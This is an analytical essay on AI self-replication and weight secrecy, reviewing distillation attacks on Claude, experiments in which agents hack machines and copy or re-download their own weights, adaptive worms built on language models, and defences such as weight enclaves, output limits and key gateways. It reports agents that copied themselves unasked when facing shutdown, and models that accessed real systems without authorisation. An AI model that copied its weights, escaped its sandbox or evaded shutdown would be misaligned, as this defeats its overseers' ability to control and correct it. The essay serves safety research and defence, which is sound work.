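Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax made more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The prompts focused on coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

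Anthropic reported larger numbers in September, when it named seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

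In the same month, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They say that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. The details need some caution. The advisory dates DeepSeek's R1 to early 2025, but the models it lists as sources for R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year. Anthropic and the US government also have an interest in the dispute.

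Even if every count of exchanges is right, they show only how much the companies collected, not how closely the resulting models resemble Claude. Hintze's study is much smaller but does measure that resemblance.

Hintze used roughly the same amount, billions of tokens, and the child model he trained was weak. The companies were in a much better position because their models had already learned language and general knowledge from other text. The answers only had to add particular skills, and the prompts targeted exactly those. But a hosted model normally returns only text, without the full set of probabilities that Hintze's child model learned from.

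### Copy or relative

Whether a successor counts as a copy depends on what has to match. Hintze's smallest models only write out their genome, so a child that writes the same genome is a copy in every respect that matters, even though its weights are different. Qwen's child matches its parent only in writing the same genome. It answers 28 questions to its parent's 79, so it is better described as a weaker related model than as a copy.

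The models that companies train on Claude's answers are even more distantly related to Claude. They have their own designs and earlier training, and often learn from several models. The US agencies list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among DeepSeek's sources, so a single model may resemble four families of models.

A relative may also inherit the parent's traits unevenly. Anthropic expects that models distilled without permission will gain dangerous abilities but are unlikely to keep the safeguards that restrain them. It reports no measurements, but the prediction is plausible because whoever chooses the prompts decides what the student learns. Such a relative may be good enough for someone who wants a model that can write code. An agent that needed a successor with all of its own abilities would do badly by teaching one, at least on the evidence from Qwen, and much better by copying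 its weight file.

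## Agents that copy their own files

An agent that can read its own weight file can copy it exactly with one command. To create a second agent, it also has to get the copy onto a computer that can run it, install an inference engine there, start the model and connect it to a harness. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI agents can do all of this without help.

### The first tests

In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai asked agents based on two open-weight models to copy themselves. The agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy on a separate file system in 50% of trials, and those based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary, reports these rates and describes the result as partly concerning, but notes gaps in the statistics.

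The group then extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They counted a copy only if it was running, had the same functions as the original and could continue without it. The agent had to gain access to a target device, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and start the harness. The researchers gave it the goal but no procedure.

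Eleven of the 32 agents copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each agent had only ten trials, so some of the other 21 may also have had the ability. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 11% chance of failing all ten.

Most of the agents began by exploring the computer to find out what they consisted of and how they ran. They then made a plan and revised it as they met obstacles. The programs that start the model and the harness already existed, so the agents only had to find, configure and run them. The target was an isolated environment on a physical server in the laboratory.

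Pan and colleagues also gave agents an unrelated task in an environment that revealed a plan to shut them down. In some trials, the agent copied itself to another device without being told to. The researchers report these cases but do not show that they are common.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the skills needed for self-replication separately, using 86 tasks in 20 families on five leading models. The tasks covered obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time.

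The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest variants. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts meets it. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Their tests don't show whether a model could have carried out the steps one after another, which later studies found to be difficult in itself.

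### Copying across a network

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed an agent on one computer and asked it to take control of a second, which had a planted weakness, and then install a working model and harness there. They ran over 1,000 experiments, and their success rates exclude runs in which a model refused to take part.

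Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19%, but it refused in 77 of its first 124 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 81%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%.

The researchers stored the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the first computer and asked Claude and GPT to install those rather than copy themselves. The developers of Claude and GPT keep the weights private, so an agent running on either model has no weight file to copy. The Claude and GPT runs measure how well a model can copy an agent, and only the Qwen runs are self-replication.

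The detailed results also show where the copying went wrong. The table counts runs in which the agent had already taken control of the second computer and begun copying.

| Model in charge | Began copying stage | Found the weight file | Copied it | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 45 | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 34 | 29 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
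| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 27 | 27 | 16 |

These five models found the description, here the weight file, in 173 of 177 runs. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, failed to find it in all nine of its attempts. In 54 of the 173 runs where the file was found, it never reached the second computer, and in another 60 it arrived but the copy never answered. Air and colleagues attribute most failures at this stage to transfers that timed out and agents that filled their context windows. The largest Qwen model's files totaled about 119 gigabytes.

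The researchers varied how much each Qwen agent was told about itself. One version of the instructions referred to the weights and configuration on the agent's current machine, another gave the model's name, and a third told the agent to examine its own deployment and reproduce it. In every version, the agent had to choose how to move the files and set them up.

Instead of moving the weights, some agents worked out that the model was available from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and downloaded it from there. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. The name of a published model can therefore be enough to find its whole weight file.

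The copies could make further copies. In one continuous run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

Multiplying these rates gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three steps on the first attempt. The researchers avoided these odds by saving each successful copy and starting many new attempts from it. A real replicator could also try again. With a 6% chance of success per attempt, it would need about 17 attempts on average, if it had enough targets and its failures didn't alert anyone.

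Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding machines with a graphics processor (GPU) powerful enough for the model, which few computers on the internet have. In their tests, every target had such a GPU, one simple weakness and no defences, and they gave the agent the target's name. Outside experts interviewed for the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI spreading on its own initiative than about criminals using agents to automate known techniques.

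Both criticisms concern how dangerous the result is, and neither undermines the narrower finding that an agent can copy its complete files and start them. Models have also been getting better at this quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

### Worms that run a language model

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading once people fix the weaknesses those attacks rely on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a test worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre GPU.

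The worm ran 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each time for seven days without human intervention. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines per run and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. One lineage reached seven generations.

The harness divided the task into eight phases, three of them for replication, and gave the model only the instructions and tools for the current phase. Ready-made tools moved the files, because small models often make mistakes when they write such commands themselves. By contrast, the agents in the Palisade study used general-purpose harnesses and chose their own transfer methods.

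A new copy of the worm also received its parent's notes on which targets remained. Notes are as easy to copy on a computer as anything else, so the worm's offspring inherit some of what the parent has learned, whereas von Neumann's inherit only a description and whatever the constructor builds from it.

Every machine in the network had at least one weakness, and none had active defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. Their experiment therefore tests how well the worm exploits the weaknesses it encounters, but not whether it could find rare targets or avoid detection.

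Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers replication on much cheaper hardware, internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware the researchers tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps from these tests, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*.

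Zhou and Freeman predicted in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. These replicators might spread slowly, doubling in number every few days, but no one could switch them all off from a central point. Like the Palisade agents, they could either copy their weights to the new device or download them again from a public site. Either way, the engine on that device would need all the weights before it could run the model.

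### Copies without weights

A copy that uses a model on another machine doesn't need its own weights. Guan and colleagues' worm relied on this to reach machines without a GPU. A copy on such a machine has its own harness and memory but sends its requests to a machine that can run the model, or to another if that one fails. The average of 20.4 machines includes these copies.

If an agent uses a model on a company's server, its copies use the same server, and the company can stop them all by shutting down the server. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, these copies would not count as complete, since they can't keep working on their own. For this reason, Pan and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models.

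The worm is harder to stop because it has no single server of that kind. Each copy on a weak machine depends on other infected machines, but not on any particular one. The group does carry its own weights, and it copies them whenever it reaches a machine with a suitable GPU. One could therefore treat the whole group as the replicator. A harness on a television box would be part of it, as a worker bee is part of a colony.

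In Dalek, Xie's design, none of the copies holds the model's weights. Each copy inherits a text description that contains the program that calls the remote model, a constructor, a copier, a controller and the runtime, the software that passes messages between these parts. In one experiment, the whole description was 48,147 characters long. The weights of Qwen3-0.6B take up about 25,000 times as much space.

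To reproduce, a Dalek machine starts a new process and builds only the constructor, copier and controller in it. It then sends the new machine the description, and the new machine's constructor builds the rest. Ordinary programs carry out all these steps. The language model corresponds to von Neumann's payload D and writes new parts for the machine. Without the model, the machine can still reproduce but can't extend its own description.

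To test what happens when part of the description is missing, Xie removed the controller program from a working machine, which could then no longer reproduce. The language model received a 1,451-character specification that explained what a controller must do but didn't include the old program. Within four minutes, the model had written a 2,112-character replacement, and the machine had produced a child and a grandchild that both inherited it. The new program worked differently from the old one but did the same job.

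So hiding the text of a short program may achieve little if the agent can obtain a specification and write another. This was a single run, and the specification came from outside. The method would not work for a weight file, because nobody can write billions of suitable numbers from a page of requirements. The closest equivalent is training a successor, which costs far more and produces a different model.

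### What the agents knew about themselves

The agents in these studies started with different amounts of information, but none had to know what its weights were.

| Study | What the agent was told about itself | What it had to find out | What it never needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | That it should copy itself, with no procedure | Which files and programs it consisted of, and what software the target lacked | The values of its weights |
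| Air and colleagues | That it should copy the setup on its machine; some versions named the model | Where the files were, and how to move and start them | The values of the weights, or whether they were its own |
| Guan and colleagues | Which phase of the task it was in, and which tools it could use | Which machines it could reach, and how to take control of them | How to write file-transfer commands, or the values of the weights |
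| Xie | Nothing, since ordinary programs do the copying | Nothing, unless a part was missing | Anything about the remote model beyond how to call it |

Pan's and Palisade's agents needed some information about themselves: which model they ran on, where its files were and how to start it. They could get this by looking through the computer. Being able to accurately report their own activations or predict their own answers would not have helped with any of this.

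The agents needed general knowledge of software from their training, and Palisade's figures suggest that this was the harder requirement. GPT-5 found the weight file in 42 runs and copied it in 20. It then had everything that describes the model, but it could not complete the installation and never got a copy to answer.

An agent also needs less understanding when other software does more of the copying. Pan's agents worked out their own plan, Guan's had tools for the awkward parts, and Dalek's copying programs need no language model. WannaCry spread around the world without one. Copying doesn't require a language model, but having one makes a replicator more adaptable, especially on unfamiliar machines.

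### Matching von Neumann's parts

An agent that copies its own files has counterparts to all of von Neumann's parts:

- The weight file, the configuration and the text of the harness together serve as the description, Φ.
- The copier, B, is a file-copy command, which duplicates these files without interpreting them.
- The constructor, A, is the inference engine together with its loader, the part that reads the weight file and sets up the network in memory.
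- The controller, C, is the agent's own series of decisions. It runs the copy command, starts the engine on the new machine and checks that the copy answers.

The weight file is therefore the agent's description, and the process uses it twice. The copy command duplicates the file's bytes without interpreting them, and the engine then reads the same bytes as instructions for building a network. Copying comes first, as in von Neumann's 1949 lectures. The parent in those lectures lost its description, but here the parent keeps it because loading a file doesn't use it up.

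Von Neumann's machine produces whatever machine its description specifies, and Claude's runs in the Palisade study show that this can be a different machine from the one doing the work. Claude made the decisions, but the files described a Qwen agent. When a Qwen agent follows the same procedure with its own files, it reproduces itself. The agent doesn't have to recognise the description as its own, since the two cases differ only in which files the agent copies.

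The match is looser in two places. Von Neumann's description covers the constructor and the copier as well as the controller, so the offspring inherits all three. An agent's files mainly describe the model and harness that make the decisions. The copy command comes with the operating system on the new machine, and the agent usually has to install an engine there. For both, the agent needs only the names of ordinary software written by others. Dalek is closer to von Neumann's design because its inherited text includes programs for all three parts, though it too relies on services from its host.

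An agent may itself also have to interpret part of the description. In some of Claude's runs, it had instructions to copy its harness and adjust the copy to use the local Qwen model. Claude had to read the code to do this, but it didn't have to examine any of the numbers in the weights file.

In Palisade's chain of copies, each new agent needed the original prompt, so the prompt had to pass from machine to machine. It included the name of the file it was stored in and an instruction to copy that file, so it worked much like the short Python program that prints itself by opening its own source file. A quine would instead have contained a description of its own text. The researchers gave every new target the same network name, so the prompt never had to change.

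An agent copies its weights to the next machine exactly, but the rest of the installation can vary. Air and colleagues found that agents used different folders, startup scripts and configuration formats. A copy that later reproduced would start from the arrangement its parent left, so these differences could in principle be inherited, like the errors in the text of Hintze's genomes. Three generations are too few to show whether any would last.

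### The machine at rest

One could reply that a weight file is the model itself, switched off, and is no more a description of the model than a parked car is a description of a car. On this view, the agent has no counterpart to von Neumann's tape, and copying it is closer to the self-inspection in Laing's machines.

A remark by Xie supports this view. He suggests that a future version of Dalek could contain its own equipment for training a language model. The training data and the training process would then be the description, and the weights would be "the product of construction", just as a running program is the product of its source code. Hintze's smallest models already work this way, with the genome as the description.

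The file still differs from a running model in some ways. One file can start any number of models at once, on different computers. The weights can also be arranged differently when the model runs. In the Palisade study, the engine split the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B between two GPUs, so the running model had a different physical layout from the file, though it did the calculations the file specifies.

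The file and the running model can also change independently. An engine typically reads the weights into memory when it starts, so the model could keep running even if someone then deleted the file. If a program changed the weights in memory without saving them, the running model would behave differently, but any copy made from the file would lack the change. This is von Neumann's distinction between damage to a machine's body and a change to its description.

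Specifying which constructor the description is for resolves most of the disagreement. An inference engine uses the weight file as a description of a running model. Training software produces that file from a different description, which consists of the training program and its data. The weight file can therefore be both a product and a description, just as a printed circuit diagram is the product of a printer and the description of a circuit. An agent needs only one of these descriptions to copy itself, and using the weight file takes much less computation than training again.

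A stronger version of the objection is that if any inert object counts as a description of itself, then every machine that can be switched off has one, and saying that agents depend on a description means very little. But the dependence has practical consequences, as the Palisade study shows. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful copier in the study, ran from a complete set of weights, but these were on Anthropic's machines, where the agent had no way to read them. It installed 29 working copies of another company's model and none of itself.

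## What withholding a description would stop

An agent can't copy a weight file that its commands can't reach, as Claude's runs in the Palisade study show. A developer could also withhold pointers, the harness text or the model's self-knowledge, with quite different results.

| Withheld from the agent | What this blocks | What this leaves open | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Exact copies of the model | Copies that call the hosted model, and successors trained on its answers | The agent can't repair its own model, and outside researchers can't examine it |
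| Key to a hosted model | Copies elsewhere that call the model | More copies in the same environment | Every request has to pass through a gateway |
| Name or location of the weight file | Little, if the agent can search the computer | Copying whatever the agent finds | Maintenance becomes harder |
| Harness text | Exact copies of the agent's tools and procedures | Copies of the model with a different harness | The agent can't fix its own tools, and outsiders can't check its instructions |
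| Self-knowledge | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | All the kinds of copying above | The model may misjudge its situation |

### Hiding weights from the agent but not from the machine

A computer can't run a model without reading its weights, because the processor has to multiply incoming numbers by them. Encryption protects the weight file in storage or in transit, but the processor normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, is an exception in principle, but it is far slower than ordinary arithmetic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable governments, assumes that the weights will be unencrypted during computation and therefore calls for chips that resist physical tampering.

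A developer can, however, keep the weights where the agent's commands can't reach them. A hosted agent runs on at least two computers. The inference server holds the weights and runs the engine, while another runs the harness and carries out the agent's commands. Only text passes between them. If the model writes a command to copy its weight file, the harness runs that command on its own computer, which doesn't have the file.

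The separation is weaker when the harness and the engine share a computer. The operating system can let the engine read the file and deny the agent access, but anyone with administrator rights can change that setting.

Confidential computing hides the weights from most of the inference server as well. The file arrives encrypted, and the chip receives the key only after proving cryptographically which software it is running. It then decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server can't read. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips don't fully achieve this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks.

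In von Neumann's terms, encryption stops the constructor but not the copier. An agent could copy an encrypted weight file perfectly, but an engine couldn't load it without the key. The key therefore becomes part of the description, and a typical key is only 32 bytes long. Thiergart and colleagues want the key kept in a separate part of the chip that the server can't read.

### Limits on outgoing data

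A weight file is much harder to move than a key because of its size. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each:

- size of the file: 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB) = 16 trillion bits
- at 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours
- at 10 GB per day: 2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB = 200 days

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. A limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on recognising an attack and gives the developer months to notice one, but it protects small files much less.

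| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 GB per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 200 days |
| Weights of a 27-billion-weight model | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 5.4 days |
| Weights of Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GB | 10 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| Text description of a Dalek machine | 48 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | Under half a second |

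Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller, which would reduce the 200 days to between 2 and 13.

The limit also has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. If each user receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes, 10 GB a day is enough for about 330,000 users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 TB of text a day, more than the entire weight file. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to be sent out.

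The server can reduce that output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before it sends an answer, and by compressing the text, which shrinks much more than weights usually do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking users' identities and requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request.

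### Weight security in practice

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, set out the framework for later standards. According to Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, the report identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five security levels. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that level 1 can withstand only amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to withstand a government that has made the developer a priority target.

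Developers have since adopted many such measures. In May 2025, Anthropic began protecting Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and preliminary limits on outgoing data made the weights harder to steal because of their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, multi-person approval, and detailed logs. By August 2026, Anthropic had also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

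Standards for these measures are still in preparation. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop with talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and the draft for level 5. It has also published its own draft guidance, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Thiergart and colleagues hope to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Their design puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that run only approved software. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

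Security also takes time that developers would otherwise spend on new models. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delay in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a similar slowdown in August 2026. Neither company has said how much of its delay was due to weight security alone.

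Most of these measures were designed to stop human thieves. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat and expect the same defences to help, but their draft has no measures specific to it. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated its weight security as only a "weak" mitigating factor against self-copying to an outside server. It gave more credit to monitoring and to the absence of any sign that the model had hidden goals. The rating was a judgement rather than a test result, and it came before the tighter security of the following months.

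A model could also start an unauthorised copy inside the developer's data centre, where the weights already are. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this. Anthropic treats it as a separate risk and relies partly on staff noticing unauthorised use of expensive chips.

### What the agent and outsiders lose

Most agents don't need to read their own weights. A coding assistant works just as well when its weights are on a distant server. Withholding the weights matters more for an agent that maintains its own model. Without access to the weights, Irregular's maintenance agent could not have retrained and replaced its model, and Fan and colleagues' 27B model could not have repaired its damaged copy. If the weights were kept in an enclave, people would have to approve the software for any such repair in advance.

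Secrecy also makes independent research harder. Palisade's researchers could measure how often a Qwen agent copies itself, but not how often a Claude agent would if it had its own weight file. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to the weights, could run that test. Most research on a model's internal workings also requires access to the weights. The models that outsiders can't examine this way are often the most capable.

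### Withholding pointers

An agent that uses a hosted model has a pointer to it, usually a web address and a secret key that identifies the customer. If the agent can read the key, it can give it to its copies. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to keep keys out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. A gateway outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent can use the model without seeing the key. A copy that left the sandbox would have a harness but no access to the model. The agent could still start a second harness inside the sandbox, and both could send requests through the same gateway.

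A key is easier to steal than a weight file, but the developer can cancel a stolen key, which it can't do with stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used Anthropic models without permission, including Claude Mythos Preview. The access had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken any weights.

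Hiding the file's name or location does much less. The agents in the Palisade study nearly always found the weight file once they began the copying stage. If a model's weights are public, hiding its name might keep the agent from downloading the same model again. But the agent could still download a different one, which may be good enough if it only needs a capable successor.

### Withholding the harness text

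A developer can hide all of the harness from the model except the prompt, which the model has to read. The tools can run on another computer, with the model receiving only their names and results.

Without the code, the agent couldn't make an exact copy of its tools and procedures. This would be a serious obstacle for an agent like Guan and colleagues' worm, whose small model relied on ready-made tools to move files. It would matter less for a more capable model, which could use a public harness or write its own. Xie's experiment, in which a language model used a specification to replace a missing controller within four minutes, suggests that writing one need not take long.

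Harness text is also hard to keep secret because it is short. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes a similar problem with the know-how behind AI models, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can give away part of it in a brief conversation. The know-how also matters for reproduction, because it is part of the description from which training produces a model.

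The drawback of hiding the harness is that the agent can't find and fix faults in its own tools. Outsiders also can't check what the developer has instructed the agent to do, or whether an action comes from the model or the surrounding code.

### Withholding self-knowledge

A developer could try to keep a model ignorant of itself by leaving facts about it out of its training text and prompts. This is difficult because a model learns about language models from ordinary text. *As a Language Model* (2026) supports an earlier finding that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthens self-knowledge but doesn't create it, so leaving out the facts at that stage may be too late. Hao and Ho (2026) argue in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that a model will form some idea of what its "I" refers to during training, even if the developer never defines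 it.

Even if the removal worked, it wouldn't obviously prevent copying. An agent that can't state its name can still list the files on a computer and copy the largest one. Copying does require general knowledge of software, but removing that knowledge would make the agent useless for most programming.

Self-knowledge might still affect whether a model is inclined to copy itself. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models to identify with different things, such as their weights or their goals. The training examples stated only what the model was and when it would cease to exist, without expressing any preferences. The researchers then asked each model whether it approved of making a complete copy of itself that would bring no practical benefit, and asked the same about an unrelated AI system.

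| What training told the model it was | Approved copying itself | Approved copying an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 15% | 0% |
| Its weights | 53% | 29% |
| Its family of models | 42% | 19% |
| Its goal | 43% | 16% |
| Its preferences | 45% | 25% |
| The process now running | 24% | 13% |

Every description increased approval, so developers have some reason to be careful about what they tell a model it is. But approval of copying an unrelated system rose too, so part of the effect had nothing to do with the model's own identity. The models also had no tools and were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so their answers don't show what they would do if they had a copy command.

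The results also don't show that less self-knowledge would make a model safer, because the models with nothing added already had whatever self-knowledge their developers had given them. A developer might instead teach a model that it is only the process now running, which increased approval of copying the least, but models taught this accepted being shut down in favour of an identical copy in 11% of answers, compared with 47% for models with nothing added.

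Keeping a model ignorant can also lead to mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. It now advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet instead of claiming there is no connection. False information is worse than missing information, but a model that knows little about its situation also has to guess.

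### An experiment nobody seems to have done

Apparently no one has published an experiment that removes a model's self-knowledge and measures whether it can still copy itself. Hao and Ho added self-descriptions and measured stated approval. Air and colleagues varied what they told each agent about itself, but the models kept everything they had learned in training.

A direct test could use Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in 33% of Palisade's runs, on an isolated network. It would need three versions of the model:

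- one trained until it can no longer give its name, its maker or the kind of system it is;
- one trained to identify itself as a different model;
- a control, trained for equally long on unrelated material, in case the extra training does damage of its own.

The researchers would first check that all three versions were equally good at ordinary programming. They would then ask each to copy itself, in some runs with a weight file that the agent's commands could read and in others with one that only the engine could read. In half of each set of runs, they would remove the model's name from the files on the computer, because an agent could otherwise look up the information its model had lost. A run would succeed only if it produced a working copy with identical weights. A separate set of runs, with an unrelated task, could test whether the versions differ in how often they copy themselves unasked.

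If copying depends on access and not on self-knowledge, the success rate should drop to zero when the file is unreadable and barely change when the self-knowledge is removed. Establishing the second result would take about 310 runs per version, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% to 23% at the usual 5% significance level. With 48 runs per version, the number Air and colleagues had for this model, researchers could reliably detect only a fall to about 10% or lower.

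### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, they are no longer secret, and an agent denied them can download them again, as some did in the Palisade study. An operator can still block the agent's access to the internet and the local file, but that protects only one computer. The developer of a hosted model has to guard its own data centres, whereas an open-weights model would need the same precautions wherever anyone runs it, and some people will deliberately leave them out. The speaker in *Security* set open weights aside as "a whole other situation".

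Companies often adapt a published model by training a small set of added weights and keeping only those private. The added weights may be a hundredth the size of the full model or smaller, so limits on outgoing data protect them poorly.

By late 2026, open-weights models are capable enough for this to matter. The five that Hao and Ho used include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, installed a working copy of a Qwen agent in 81% of Palisade's runs. If the same gap applies to this skill, a Chinese model should match that result by about February 2027. An agent running on such a model could copy its own weights if the developer had published them.

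Publication also weakens the case for keeping related research secret. Hao and Ho plan to release their trained models, including those whose answers more often approve of self-copying. They argue that withholding these models would prevent other researchers from checking the results and would offer little protection, since the original models are public and the paper explains the training.

### Access or understanding

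The case for secrecy is strong for a hosted model. The developer controls the few places where the weights are stored, and there is no evidence that a model could write them out from memory. An agent that can't read its weights can only make a poor substitute, either a weaker successor or a copy that the developer can cut off. This protection doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour or ignorance, because an agent could know what weights are and where the developer keeps its own, and still be unable to copy them.

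That last point also supports the opposite view, that the effort spent hiding information from the model should go into permissions, network limits and control of computing hardware instead. An agent's ability to copy its weights depends on whether it has access to them, not on whether it understands them. Every copy of a large model also needs suitable chips, whether its weights came from a protected server, a public website or a new round of training. And a single leak can end secrecy permanently.

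The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "secrecy" can mean keeping a file out of the agent's reach or keeping the model ignorant about itself. For hosted models, the evidence supports keeping the file out of reach. It doesn't support keeping the model ignorant as a way to prevent copying, although what a model learns about itself may influence what it tries to do.

Access will be hardest to restrict for agents that do AI research, because training and testing models is their job. Thiergart and colleagues expect level 5 to be used mainly by companies close to automating that research. Among other measures, they suggest keeping the most capable model inside the enclave and letting out only its high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out.
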